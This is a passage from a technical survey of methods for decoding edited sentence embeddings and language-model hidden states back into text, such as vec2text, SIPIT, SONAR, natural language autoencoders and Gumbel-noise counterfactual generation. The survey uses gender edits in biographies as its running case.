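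A reconstruction only partly controls for this. When the inverter reconstructs a man's biography, it writes "he", so its learned associations with "she" affect the text only after a male-to-female edit. For example, the nursing certificate in Dr. Ahn's decoded biography could come from the edited vector, or the inverter could have added it because it had already written "she" and such details often follow. One could weaken these associations by including each biography in the fine-tuning data twice, once as written and once with the pronouns, titles and first names swapped, each paired with its own embedding. Professions and phrases would then be about equally common with either pronoun.

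The search settings trade accuracy against computing time. In the 2023 results, 20 steps gave nearly all the benefit of 50, and beam search helped most with exact recovery. When time is limited, Seputis and colleagues advise adding steps before widening the beam. A beam width of 4 gives up to 16 candidates per step, so 20 steps require encoding up to 320 texts per biography. For the 14,560 biographies that Avitan and colleagues analysed, each edit would require up to about 4.7 million encodings.

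Avitan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which corrector they used. According to the appendix, they trained their own on biographies, but according to the main text, they decoded with the Natural Questions corrector released by Morris and colleagues. That corrector was trained on 32-token passages, so they would have applied it to texts up to twice as long. The main text also reads as if they fine-tuned the corrector anew at every step, whereas vec2text trains it once and reuses it. For a replication, training a new corrector on full-length texts is safer, but it is the compute-intensive part of the method. On five GPUs, Elaasar and Lopes needed about 4 hours to train the first-guess model for GTR-base and 28 to train the corrector.

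*Intervention Lens* doesn't report a BLEU score for the finished inverter. The closest measure is the accuracy of an occupation classifier that Avitan and colleagues trained on biographies reconstructed from unedited embeddings. It was 81.5%, compared with 86.4% for a classifier trained on the original biographies, so inversion alone evidently lost or garbled some of the information about people's work. Before decoding any edited vectors, anyone who trains an inverter should measure BLEU on held-out biographies and count how often the inverter preserves names, places and degrees.

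### When the target is an edited vector

With an ordinary embedding, vec2text has a reliable sign of success. If the similarity reaches exactly 1, Morris and colleagues are willing to assume that the text is the original, because they found no evidence of different texts sharing an embedding. An edited vector offers no such sign. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, for example, and adding a difference of means usually produces some other length, which no text can have. Rescaling the vector fixes the length, but its direction may still belong to no text. (For token-level hidden states there is a proof that edited states generally have no exact source text.)

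The remaining distance may then never reach zero, however good the search is. In the corrector's training, any difference between the two vectors meant that the guess had the wrong words. With an edited target, part of the difference would remain under any wording, but the corrector still receives that part as input and can respond only by changing more words.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, analyse a similar problem with noisy embeddings. In their setting the encoder adds fresh noise every time, so both the target and the guess's vector are off. With $z$ for the clean target vector, the corrector gets

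$$\big(z - \mathrm{enc}(\hat{x})\big) + (\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)$$

where the first part is the difference in content and the second is noise. For 768 dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise part has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the first part shrinks but the second doesn't, and the search starts to favour texts that happen to match the noise.

Wang and colleagues derive this from the formula instead of observing it step by step. When they trained a network to remove the noise before inversion, BLEU rose by about 154% relative to vec2text on noisy embeddings. That fits their explanation, though a cleaner target vector would help under almost any explanation.

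An edit differs from noise in two ways. It displaces only the target, since the guess's vector is exact, and the mean-difference edit adds the same vector to every text's embedding. Random noise would cause different mistakes in different biographies, which would partly average out, but a constant residual could push all the biographies towards the same words, which would look just like a stereotype in a word count.

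The search itself can go wrong even with a perfect corrector. Let $\delta$ be the edit's displacement of the original embedding, and let $d$ be the displacement that leads to the embedding of the ideal counterfactual, where only the gender has changed. The ideal counterfactual is closer to the target than the original text is if

$$\delta \cdot d > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d \rVert^2$$

In words, the edit must carry the vector more than halfway from the original text to its counterfactual. If it doesn't, the original text is the better match, and a thorough search will restore the old gender. Now suppose that an extra detail would move the counterfactual's embedding by a further $g$. The search prefers the text with the extra detail if

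$$(\delta - d) \cdot g > \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert g \rVert^2$$

so it invents details that point in roughly the same direction as the leftover, $\delta - d$. (vec2text ranks by cosine and not by distance, but for embeddings of length 1 the order is the same.)

In a made-up example, a male lawyer's biography is at (0, 0), the same biography about a woman is at (4, 0), and mentioning family law adds 2 to the second coordinate. A weak edit moves the vector from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0.75), which is 1.7 from the original text and 2.6 from the woman's version, so the search goes back to "he". An edit twice as strong reaches (3, 1.5), which is 1.8 from the woman's version but only 1.1 from a woman's biography that mentions family law, so the search adds a mention of family law.

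In both cases, a better search finds the unwanted text more reliably. Extra steps and a wider beam improve reconstructions, but they could make the counterfactual worse when the target has been edited. The added text about family law may still show correctly what the edit did, if real texts about family law lie in that direction. If the leftover points to a region with no real text, the added words may be meaningless.

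All of this is inference from how vec2text works. Existing measurements cover unedited vectors, where more correction steps usually help; noisy vectors, where the search breaks down; and texts of the wrong length, where the search can stall. No study seems to have tracked an edited vector through the correction steps to see when the concept flips or flips back.

The published samples are suggestive at best. In one sample from Avitan and colleagues, about a nurse named Naomi, the text decoded after a female-to-male MiMiC edit still calls her "she" but changes her master's degree from nursing to cardiology. The edit may have been too weak, or the first guess may have used "he" before a later step restored "she", and the final text would be the same in both cases.

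The inverter's errors can change when the embedding is edited. In another sample, the text reconstructed from the unedited embedding places Metropolitan State College "in DeKalb, MN", while the text decoded after LEACE correctly places it in Denver. Comparing the two texts therefore doesn't cancel out inversion error in any single biography.

Saving every intermediate text and its similarity to the target can help a builder decide whether to change the number of steps or the strength of the edit. If the new pronoun appears early and later vanishes, fewer steps may help. If it never appears, the edit probably needs to be stronger. Another useful test is to decode a few hundred biographies after 0, 1, 5 and 20 steps and compare each set with versions in which a rule has swapped the gender. The best number of steps may differ between reconstructions and counterfactuals, but the reconstructions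 used for comparison should have the same number of steps as the edited texts.

Another option is to move the edited vector back towards real embeddings before decoding, as Wang and colleagues do with noisy embeddings. Their training method relies on Gaussian noise of known size, and an edit does not fit that description. But someone who has the encoder can add noise to clean embeddings and train a network to remove it. The network might also remove the edit, so one should check with a probe that the cleaned vector still encodes the target gender.

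### Inverters that need no training for each encoder

vec2text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings for every new encoder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, avoid this with a method called ZSInvert. A general language model proposes the next token, and a beam search keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are most similar to the target. The first prompt is just "tell me a story". After that, the prompt asks for a sentence similar to the best text so far, and the search starts again. Finally, a correction model combines several candidates into one text. Zhang and colleagues trained this model once, on one encoder's errors, and it also improved the results for three others.

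ZSInvert's texts are much rougher than those from vec2text. On 32-token passages with GTR-base, ZSInvert's F1 score for shared tokens was 54 out of 100, while vec2text reached 80 after a single correction, though on different passages. Without the correction model, ZSInvert's output can be barely grammatical. An email about a picture that was making money was decoded as "yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!"

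The correction model might well remove the edit when decoding an edited vector. It never receives the target vector, and with GTR-base it made the text more like the original but lowered the similarity to the target from 0.94 to 0.87. Leaving it out, as Zhang and colleagues did for emails, keeps the text closer to the vector.

ZSInvert has no corrector trained to explain every difference in words, and Zhang and colleagues claim that it still works with noise of 0.01. That may make it more robust to edits, but it also picks the closest text, so the halfway condition still applies. It is also slow. At 90 seconds per passage, one GPU would take about 15 days to decode 14,560 biographies.

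*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) summarises two other methods, which translate between encoders. ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues (2025), trains one generator for the attacker's own encoder, then uses a few examples to fit a linear map from the other encoder's vectors to the attacker's. Zero2Text (2026) has a language model propose sentences and keeps updating a linear map between the two spaces to score them. A linear map would turn a constant shift in one space into a constant shift in the other, so a mean-difference edit should carry over, but any part of the edit that the map fits poorly would be lost or distorted.

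At present these methods seem more useful for checking the main inverter than for replacing it. If a vec2text model fine-tuned on biographies and a search without that training both add family law after the edit but not before, the addition is less likely to come from the inverter's own biases.

### Encoders trained together with a decoder

vec2text has to invert an encoder that somebody else trained for another purpose. A text autoencoder avoids the problem by training an encoder and a decoder together: the encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, and the decoder learns to restore the sentence from it. Decoding then takes a single pass, with no guesses to correct.

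Joint training doesn't guarantee that the decoder can handle edited vectors. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) compares a plain autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each sentence as a small region instead of a single point, so that the regions fill the space between sentences. When decoding points along a straight line between two sentence vectors, the plain autoencoder's output changes abruptly and includes ungrammatical text, while the variational one produces mostly grammatical sentences. This helps with editing, since an edited vector also lies between or beyond those of known sentences. But the variational autoencoder reconstructs long sentences less faithfully than short ones.

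Researchers have edited sentence embeddings for years, mostly to change tense or sentiment. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) trains an autoencoder to restore sentences from corrupted versions, which makes the embedding space smoother. The paper then changes a sentence's tense by applying the mean-difference edit, with means from only 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, and decoding the result. Several of the other autoencoders it tested either failed to change the tense or also changed the meaning.

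*Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to the sentiment of whole reviews. A classifier judged 83.4% of the edited reviews to be positive. This per-text flip rate does not show whether an edited review still discusses the same restaurant. The paper lists content-preserving edits as future work.

The strength of the edit matters here too. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) multiplies a sentiment vector by factors from 1 to 5 and reports the best result. Picking the best of several results makes a method look better than it will be on new data. Choosing the factor on separate texts avoids this problem.

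SONAR is probably the most capable current option. It represents a sentence in any of many languages as one vector of 1,024 numbers. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that SONAR's 24-layer encoder and 24-layer decoder both come from a translation model. SONAR is trained to translate, to restore the input sentence (in some cases from a corrupted version), and to give translations of the same sentence nearby vectors. *SPARTA* uses SONAR to generate paraphrases by searching among the vectors, so SONAR's decoder can produce usable text from at least some vectors that no encoder computed.

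Further evidence comes from *SONAR-LLM* (2025), a language model that predicts the vector of the next sentence, which SONAR's fixed decoder turns into words. The model is trained to produce vectors that the decoder decodes correctly. An edit such as MiMiC is not trained this way, so it could still produce vectors that the decoder decodes badly. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which extends SONAR to many more languages, further fine-tuned the decoder on the finished encoder's vectors, partly for use with such language models.

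No study seems to have flipped gender in SONAR's vectors and then checked what else changed. The experiment would be fairly simple, since the edits require only vectors and labels. SONAR works on sentences, so one would have to encode and edit each sentence of a biography separately. Sentences without any sign of gender would need care, because an edit fitted to whole biographies may change them too much.

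Text decoded from SONAR would show what SONAR associates with gender. Learning about GTR-base, or an encoder already used in a hiring system, still requires inverting that encoder.

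## Decoding the token-level hidden states of a language model

A language model such as GPT-2 produces one hidden state per token at each layer, so a 72-token biography has 72 vectors per layer instead of a single sentence embedding. One can recover the text exactly from all the unedited vectors of one layer without training an inverter, but exact recovery is not guaranteed after the vectors are edited.

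### Why different texts have different hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, in which a hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial values of the model's parameters.

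To see how the proof works, take two texts *s* and *s'*, write θ for the model's parameters and $r$ for the last-token hidden state, and define

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The texts collide when $h(\theta) = 0$. Every part of the model is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning a power series describes it around each point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one parameter setting that gives the two texts different states, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere, and a random starting point has zero probability of causing a collision. Training doesn't produce a collision either, because a gradient step almost never maps a region with volume to a set without any.

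An engineer could still create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also doesn't cover rounding the parameters to a few bits. But Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs. They then took the ten texts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. In the first comparison, the smallest distance for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last, both well above the collision threshold of 0.000001. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions.

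The theorem doesn't cover GTR-base, the encoder from the earlier sections, which reads text in both directions.

### Recovering a text one token at a time

Knowing that only one text fits doesn't tell us how to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position. Suppose we have the hidden states for "She received her undergraduate degree from Emory University". The recovery runs as follows:

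1. Run the model on each token in the vocabulary as a one-token text, until one of them reproduces the observed state at position 1. That token is "She".
2. Keep "She" as the prefix, try each token after it, and stop when the state at position 2 matches. That gives "She received".
3. Continue until every position has a token.

In the worst case, this means trying every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes 2.3 million trials for a 72-token biography and Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and on Mistral it tried an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 60 tokens, per position.

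On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. Ten of the texts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. This is an advantage over vec2text, which can use patterns learned in training to fill in information missing from the vector.

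SIPIT needs the states at all positions. The last state alone identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from it to future work.

SIPIT also provably tolerates small errors in the states. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens produce after the correct prefix. If the error at each position is smaller than $\Delta/2$, SIPIT still returns the original text. This tolerance can also be a problem for us, because an edit displaces the state too. If the displacement at each position is smaller than $\Delta/2$, SIPIT will undo the edit and return the original biography. If it is larger, the guarantee no longer applies.

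### What gradient-based inversion found on GPT-2

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, study a slower method that shows more of what goes wrong in decoding. At each position, they start from an arbitrary input vector, which needn't be the embedding of any token, and adjust it by gradient descent until GPT-2 Small produces nearly the observed state. They then look up the tokens nearest to that vector, run each through the model, and keep the first one that reproduces the state within a tolerance. If none does, they keep the nearest token.

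With up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, this method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 texts. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the longer candidate list, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates and 2,000 steps, the method recovered about 84%, so much of the gain probably comes from the extra steps. On the same 100 texts, SIPIT was right every time and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 seconds for this method.

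Unlike vec2text, which tends to get names, dates and numbers wrong, the gradient method recovers them almost perfectly but fails on "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of its 542 wrong tokens, 417 begin a new word. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of very common words lie close together, so a tiny error can lead to the wrong token. Because "he" and "she" are also very common, a study of gender that uses this method should first measure how often it recovers pronouns from unedited states.

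One can also detect the method's failures by running each chosen token through the model and measuring how far the resulting state is from the observed one. Summed over a text, this error stays around 10⁻¹¹ if every token is right. After one wrong token it jumps, and by the end of the text it is about ten orders of magnitude higher. With an edited state, however, the error would be large whichever token one chose. A low error before the look-up would not be a reliable check either, because an input vector that corresponds to no word can match a state that no text produces.

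### Why no text matches an edited state

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered hidden states almost surely match no text. Steering adds the same vector $v$, multiplied by a strength λ, to the hidden state at every position, and researchers mostly use it to change what a model writes. If $v$ is the difference between two class means, steering is the mean-difference edit applied to hidden states.

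The proof uses a counting argument. Texts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could list them all, along with the states they produce. These states are isolated points in a continuous space that is almost entirely empty. Exactly one shift leads from any given point to another, so one could also list the shifts between real states. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being on that list.

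A difference of means isn't random, though, because it comes from the same model whose states it shifts. With only one text per class, the vector would be the difference between two real states, and adding it to one would give the other exactly. Mishra and colleagues require at least two texts per class, with some variety in their length and wording. They then treat the vector, like the states, as a function of the model's parameters, and repeat Nikolaou and colleagues' argument. The distance between the shifted state and any given real state is zero either for all parameters or only for a set with no volume, and they rule out the first case by constructing a parameter setting where the distance isn't zero. They also show that if someone chooses a vector so that the shifted state matches a real one at one position, the match almost surely fails at the next.

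Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3.2 and Gemma 3 with one billion parameters each, and Qwen-2.5 with half a billion. They used two steering vectors, one for the tendency to refuse requests and one for an "evil" persona, on ten prompts each. SIPIT recovered the prompts from unedited states, where one token at each position had a distance near zero, about ten times smaller than that of the next-best token. It failed on steered states at the first token for every model and prompt, because no token had a distance near zero. The distances are plotted but not listed, and Gemma's are on a larger scale because its hidden states are larger, so the gaps can't be compared across models.

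The theorem excludes only exact matches. It would hold even for a shift of a millionth, from which SIPIT could still recover the original text. It doesn't show how close the nearest text is or whether that text has the intended change, and Mishra and colleagues leave the first question to future work. The proof also doesn't cover models with rounded parameters, though a 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results.

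The result may also hold for sentence embeddings and for edits like MiMiC that do more than add a fixed vector, but this is an inference. The counting argument still applies, since a countable set of texts has at most countably many embeddings. However, the proof that a vector computed from the encoder itself isn't special may not carry over. It would be surprising if an edited embedding exactly matched the embedding of a text, but no theorem here rules it out.

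### Searching for the nearest text

Since an exact match is almost certainly out of reach, decoding an edited state means searching for a text whose states are close to it. If $\tilde h_t$ is the edited state at position *t* and $h_t(x)$ is the state that a text *x* produces there, the search is for

$$s' = \arg\min_x \sum_t \lVert A\,\big(h_t(x) - \tilde h_t\big) \rVert^2$$

The matrix *A* determines how much each direction counts. Leaving it out gives the ordinary distance.

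Mishra and colleagues tried decoding the steered states by taking the closest token at each position under the ordinary distance. This usually returned the original prompt word for word, even with stronger steering. One prompt asked for advice for someone who wants to get ahead quickly in their career. The steered Llama model suggested not wasting time on "mediocre people". But the text closest to the steered states was the original question, and the model responded to that text with its usual answer about setting clear goals.

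This is the problem from the last section, where the original text remains the best match if an edit moves a vector less than halfway to its counterfactual. Gender may be an easier case. An evil persona isn't a property of the question's wording, so the right counterfactual is unclear, whereas a biography of a woman has an obvious counterpart that differs by one or two words. But a gender edit still has to move the state at "She" more than halfway to the state at "He", and those states also differ in ways unrelated to gender.

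Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one coordinate mostly identifies the word and another holds its gender. "She" is at (0, 0), "He" is at (6, 2), and the edit moves the state of "She" to (0, 2), which matches the gender coordinate of "He". The edited state is 2 away from "She" and 6 away from "He", so the search returns "She". If we multiply the gender coordinate by ten before measuring, the distance to "She" becomes 20 while the distance to "He" stays 6, so the search returns "He". But if "Mr" is at (5, 2), it is closer still, at a distance of 5, so the search returns "Mr" and the decoded text begins "Mr received".

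Giving gender more weight therefore makes flips more likely but constrains everything else less. Whitening is a reasonable compromise because it stops a few directions with large values from dominating the distance, but it doesn't ensure that gender gets the right weight. I'd test several choices of *A* on biographies that have a rule-generated gender-swapped version. The test requires no search, because it only involves running the model on both versions and measuring which one's hidden states are closer to the edited states. If the original is closer, even a thorough search using that distance will not produce the swapped version.

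One could also compare what the model would write next rather than its states, though this can favour different texts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of steered answers before a prompt. With 32 or more, the Llama model began to give similar answers, yet its states were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Comparing outputs suits someone who wants a text with the same effect on the model as the edit, but comparing states is better for finding out what the edited state encodes.

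The recovery algorithms also need changes before they can search for a nearest text:

- SIPIT stops at the first token that matches. With no match to stop at, it has to score the whole vocabulary at every position. For a 72-token biography and Llama-3.1-8B's 128,255 tokens, that is about 9.2 million trials.
- The gradient method falls back on the token whose embedding is nearest to the input vector it found. It should instead keep the candidate whose hidden state is closest to the target.
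- Both assume that the decoded text has as many tokens as the original, which a change from "actor" to "actress" can violate.
- Both fix one token before moving to the next. If the search keeps "She" at position 1, it computes all later candidates on the assumption that the text is about a woman. Keeping several partial texts, as vec2text does with beam search, would allow "He" to win later on the strength of the following positions.

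### Models that describe a hidden state

A different approach is to train a language model to write about a vector. In LatentQA, researchers take hidden states from a conversation they know something about and train a model to answer questions about the conversation from those states alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant is about to discuss quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

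*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained on about a million examples of several such tasks. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours of GPU time. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), these models tend to give vague answers and make things up. They are also hard to evaluate, because they may rebuild the surrounding text from the vector and answer from that text.

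The training task useful for decoding, sometimes called PastLens, trains a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens that precede a given hidden state. The trained model inverts single hidden states, much as vec2text's first-guess model inverts sentence embeddings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this task only to prepare models for answering questions. A model trained this way would be worth trying on edited states, with the same caution about learned habits.

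Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a hidden state without being asked questions about it. One model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and another, the reconstructor, turns it back into a hidden state. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote of the texts that produced the hidden states. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the hidden state. The descriptions preserve 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

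In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such descriptions work on edited states. They combined the hidden states of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description mentioned the fourth word, "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations and four models, 80% to 87% of descriptions mentioned the fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies in which the description of the third word alone never mentioned the fourth.

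This is encouraging because adding the difference between two words is a small version of the mean-difference edit. But the third word, "woman" in the example, also appeared in the descriptions in 45% to 78% of cases. These were also single words in a fixed, very short prompt, and a biography has many more details that a description could get wrong.

### The state or the describer's habits

A description can sound right because the verbalizer has learned what descriptions usually sound like. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, tests this by changing the summaries that an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B first learns from. In one version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into every summary. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. So training removes habits that take up space and carry no information.

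In another version, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. The finished autoencoder preserved 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained on normal summaries. Yet a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal autoencoder, whose share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The Qwen model is small, and the post reports better figures for Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. Of that autoencoder's claims, 64% of those about themes were plausible, 28% of those about named entities, and 24% of those about details.

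Good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Vec2text checks each guess with the original encoder, whereas an autoencoder checks its descriptions with a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, and the two can learn to use false statements that still distinguish one vector from another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction. But a false claim loosely related to the text could also still help reconstruction after being paraphrased.

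*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result from Chalnev, who developed the method independently. The descriptions from his version were specific enough to identify the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better.

Experiments that change the state directly are more convincing, though they leave some doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of a state in which Claude seemed to be planning a rhyme on "rabbit" and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse". They converted both descriptions to vectors and added the difference to the original state. The rhyme changed to match about half the time, which suggests that the description captured something the model used. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a state can respond to a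 manipulation as expected and still mean something different from its description. If a description mentions a man after a gender edit, the verbalizer may be responding to a masculine pronoun, or to an occupation more common among men in the data.

A useful control is to test what a reader could infer without the hidden state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. It asks Qwen3-8B to name the writer's native language, either from the essay or from descriptions of its hidden states, using 32 phrasings of the question. One could run the same test for gender, using biographies from which a rule has removed names, pronouns and titles.

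### Why a description is not a counterfactual text

Even a perfectly accurate description of an edited state can't replace a decoded counterfactual. In our opening example, the description might mention a man with a law degree, a formal biography, and a sentence about to name a university. An occupation classifier is built for biographies, so its output on this description would reflect the description's style and its explicit mention of law. Subtracting the classifier's output on the original biography would therefore not give the effect of gender.

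Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer also receives only a single hidden state, so each description covers one position, and much of it is about the latest token and what might follow. A language model could expand the description into a full biography, but it would have to invent whatever the description left out. At the accuracy reported for details, most of the schools and dates in the description would also be wrong.

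Descriptions are more useful as a second check on what the edit changed. One can generate several descriptions of the same state before and after the edit and count which themes become more common. If the descriptions mention nursing more often after a male-to-female edit, and the decoded biographies do too, the inverter is less likely to have invented the association. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in the descriptions are more reliable when they concern themes and when they recur at neighbouring positions, so these are the claims to count.

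## Continuing generation from an edited state

A model can continue generating text from a steered state even though that state almost surely matches no prompt, because the model only has to pick a next token.

If we edit the hidden states of a finished biography, however, we get only the sentence that might come after it. To get something comparable to the biography itself, we have to cut it off after a few words and use those words as the prompt. The procedure is much the same for every edit:

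1. Choose a layer and fit the edit on hidden states from that layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt. At the chosen layer, replace the state *h* at each chosen position with *f*(*h*), and let the remaining layers compute from the result.
3. Sample the next token from the resulting probabilities and append it to the text.
4. Run the model on the new token, either editing its state too or leaving it alone. Return to step 3 until the text ends or reaches a length limit.

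### Where to edit, and for how long

The choice of layer determines how far the edit can spread. The last layer's state is used only to compute probabilities for the next token. An edit there can make "she" more likely, but it affects the rest of the text only if the model writes "she". If the edit is made at an earlier layer, every layer above it can pass the change on to later positions. For their gender edit, Ravfogel and colleagues chose layer 16 in both GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b because edits at that layer had turned male pronouns into female ones in preliminary trials.

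Editing every position in the prompt is a safer default than editing only the words that obviously carry the concept, such as names and pronouns, which may miss much of it. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) traced how a suggestion in the prompt influenced a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas. Much of the influence passed through the wording of the question and through line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Information about gender could likewise pass through the comma after a name.

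An edit to the prompt's representations can affect tokens generated later, because most implementations store what each layer computed for earlier tokens and reuse it. An implementation that recomputes the prompt at every step must repeat the edit each time, or the edit is lost without an error.

Ravfogel and colleagues instead edited the state of every generated token. This gives a stronger effect, but it pushes every token towards "female biography", including those in a sentence about the person's father. Text full of "she" would be better evidence that the model had carried the change forward if it followed a single edit, because editing every token can produce each "she" directly.

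The effect of an edit also depends on when it is made. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a little random noise to a single hidden state at the last token of the reasoning, just before the answer, then lets the model continue and checks whether its answer changes. Noise in the middle of the reasoning can change the reasoning unpredictably, and once the answer has begun, its first words largely determine the rest. In a biography, the equivalent point is just before the first pronoun. After two sentences with "he", the model is likely to write "he" again regardless of the edit.

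Random noise can change an answer, so a changed continuation is weak evidence that an edit changed the intended concept, unless a random edit of the same size has less effect.

### Pairing the edited text with an unedited one

Because the model samples its tokens, two runs usually differ even without an edit. So how we pair the runs affects how much of their difference we can attribute to the edit.

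Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, "he" and "she". It gives each a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Before the edit, the logits are 2 for "he" and 1 for "she", so "she" has a probability of 27%. The edit swaps the two logits, which raises that probability to 73%. We could pair the outputs from before and after the edit by sampling each independently, by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), or by sampling both with the same random noise.

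| Pairing | Pairs that differ without an edit | "He" becomes "she" after the edit | "She" becomes "he" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 39% | 53% | 7% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Same noise | 0% | 46% | 0% |

Independent samples are fine for averages. With enough of them, the share of "she" shows the rise from 27% to 73%. But a single pair gives very little evidence of the edit's effect, because the two texts also differ by chance, and reading such pairs side by side can easily lead readers to see stereotypes that aren't there.

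Greedy decoding removes differences due to chance, but it makes the edit look all-or-nothing. In this example, it turns every "he" into "she". If the edit had moved the logits only to (1.6, 1.5), greedy decoding would have shown no change, even though the probability of "she" would have risen to almost half. Greedy decoding also can't show how a particular sampled text would have read after the edit, because it never produces that text.

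Sharing the noise avoids both problems for the first token that could change. The 46% equals the rise in the probability of "she", and no pair changes in the opposite direction.

### The Gumbel-max trick

To share noise, we have to separate the model's computation from chance. The Gumbel-max trick does this by adding a random number to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. With $\ell_t(w)$ for the logit of token *w* at position *t* and $u_t(w)$ for the noise, the original token and its counterpart from the edited model are

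$$w_t = \arg\max_w \big(\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big), \qquad \tilde w_t = \arg\max_w \big(\tilde\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big)$$

Each noise value comes from a Gumbel distribution and is computed as −log(−log *r*), where *r* is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the chance of selecting each token is exactly the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the noise is 0.3 for "he" and 0.1 for "she". Before the edit, the totals are 2.3 and 1.1, so the model writes "he". After the edit, they are 1.3 and 2.1, so it writes "she". If the noise is instead 1.8 for "he" and 0.1 for "she", the totals are 3.8 and 1.1 before the edit and 2.8 and 2.1 after it, so the model writes "he" both times. The model still writes "he" after this edit if the noise for "he" exceeds the noise for "she" by more than 1.

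The same mechanism can preserve details. If the model gives "Emory" a probability of one in a thousand, an independent sample will almost never produce it again. With shared noise, the second generation reuses the random values that led to "Emory" the first time, so the name stays unless the edit shifts the probabilities enough to change the selection.

### Inferring the noise behind an existing text

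If we generate the original ourselves, we can save the noise. For an existing text, such as a biography from the web, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it. They treat the text as if the model had sampled it and draw noise values that would have led to exactly those tokens. For an observed "he" with logits (2, 1), this works as follows:

1. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log(e^2 + e^1) \approx 2.31$. Say it is 2.3.
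2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit, allowing only values below the winner's. For "she", say it is 1.1.
3. Subtract the logits. This leaves noise of 0.3 for "he" and 0.1 for "she".

With this noise, the edited model generates "she". But many other noise values would also have produced the original "he". If the first draw had been 3.8, the noise would have been 1.8 and 0.1, and "he" would have stayed. An observed text therefore has a distribution of counterfactuals, so it makes sense to draw several. In this example, 63% of the counterfactuals contain "she". If the edited text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise.

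The 63% is lower than the 73% from a fresh sample because we condition on the model having written "he" the first time, which makes noise that favours "he" more likely. The flip rate among such pairs therefore understates how often the edited model would write "she" in a fresh sample.

### A noise model that data cannot confirm

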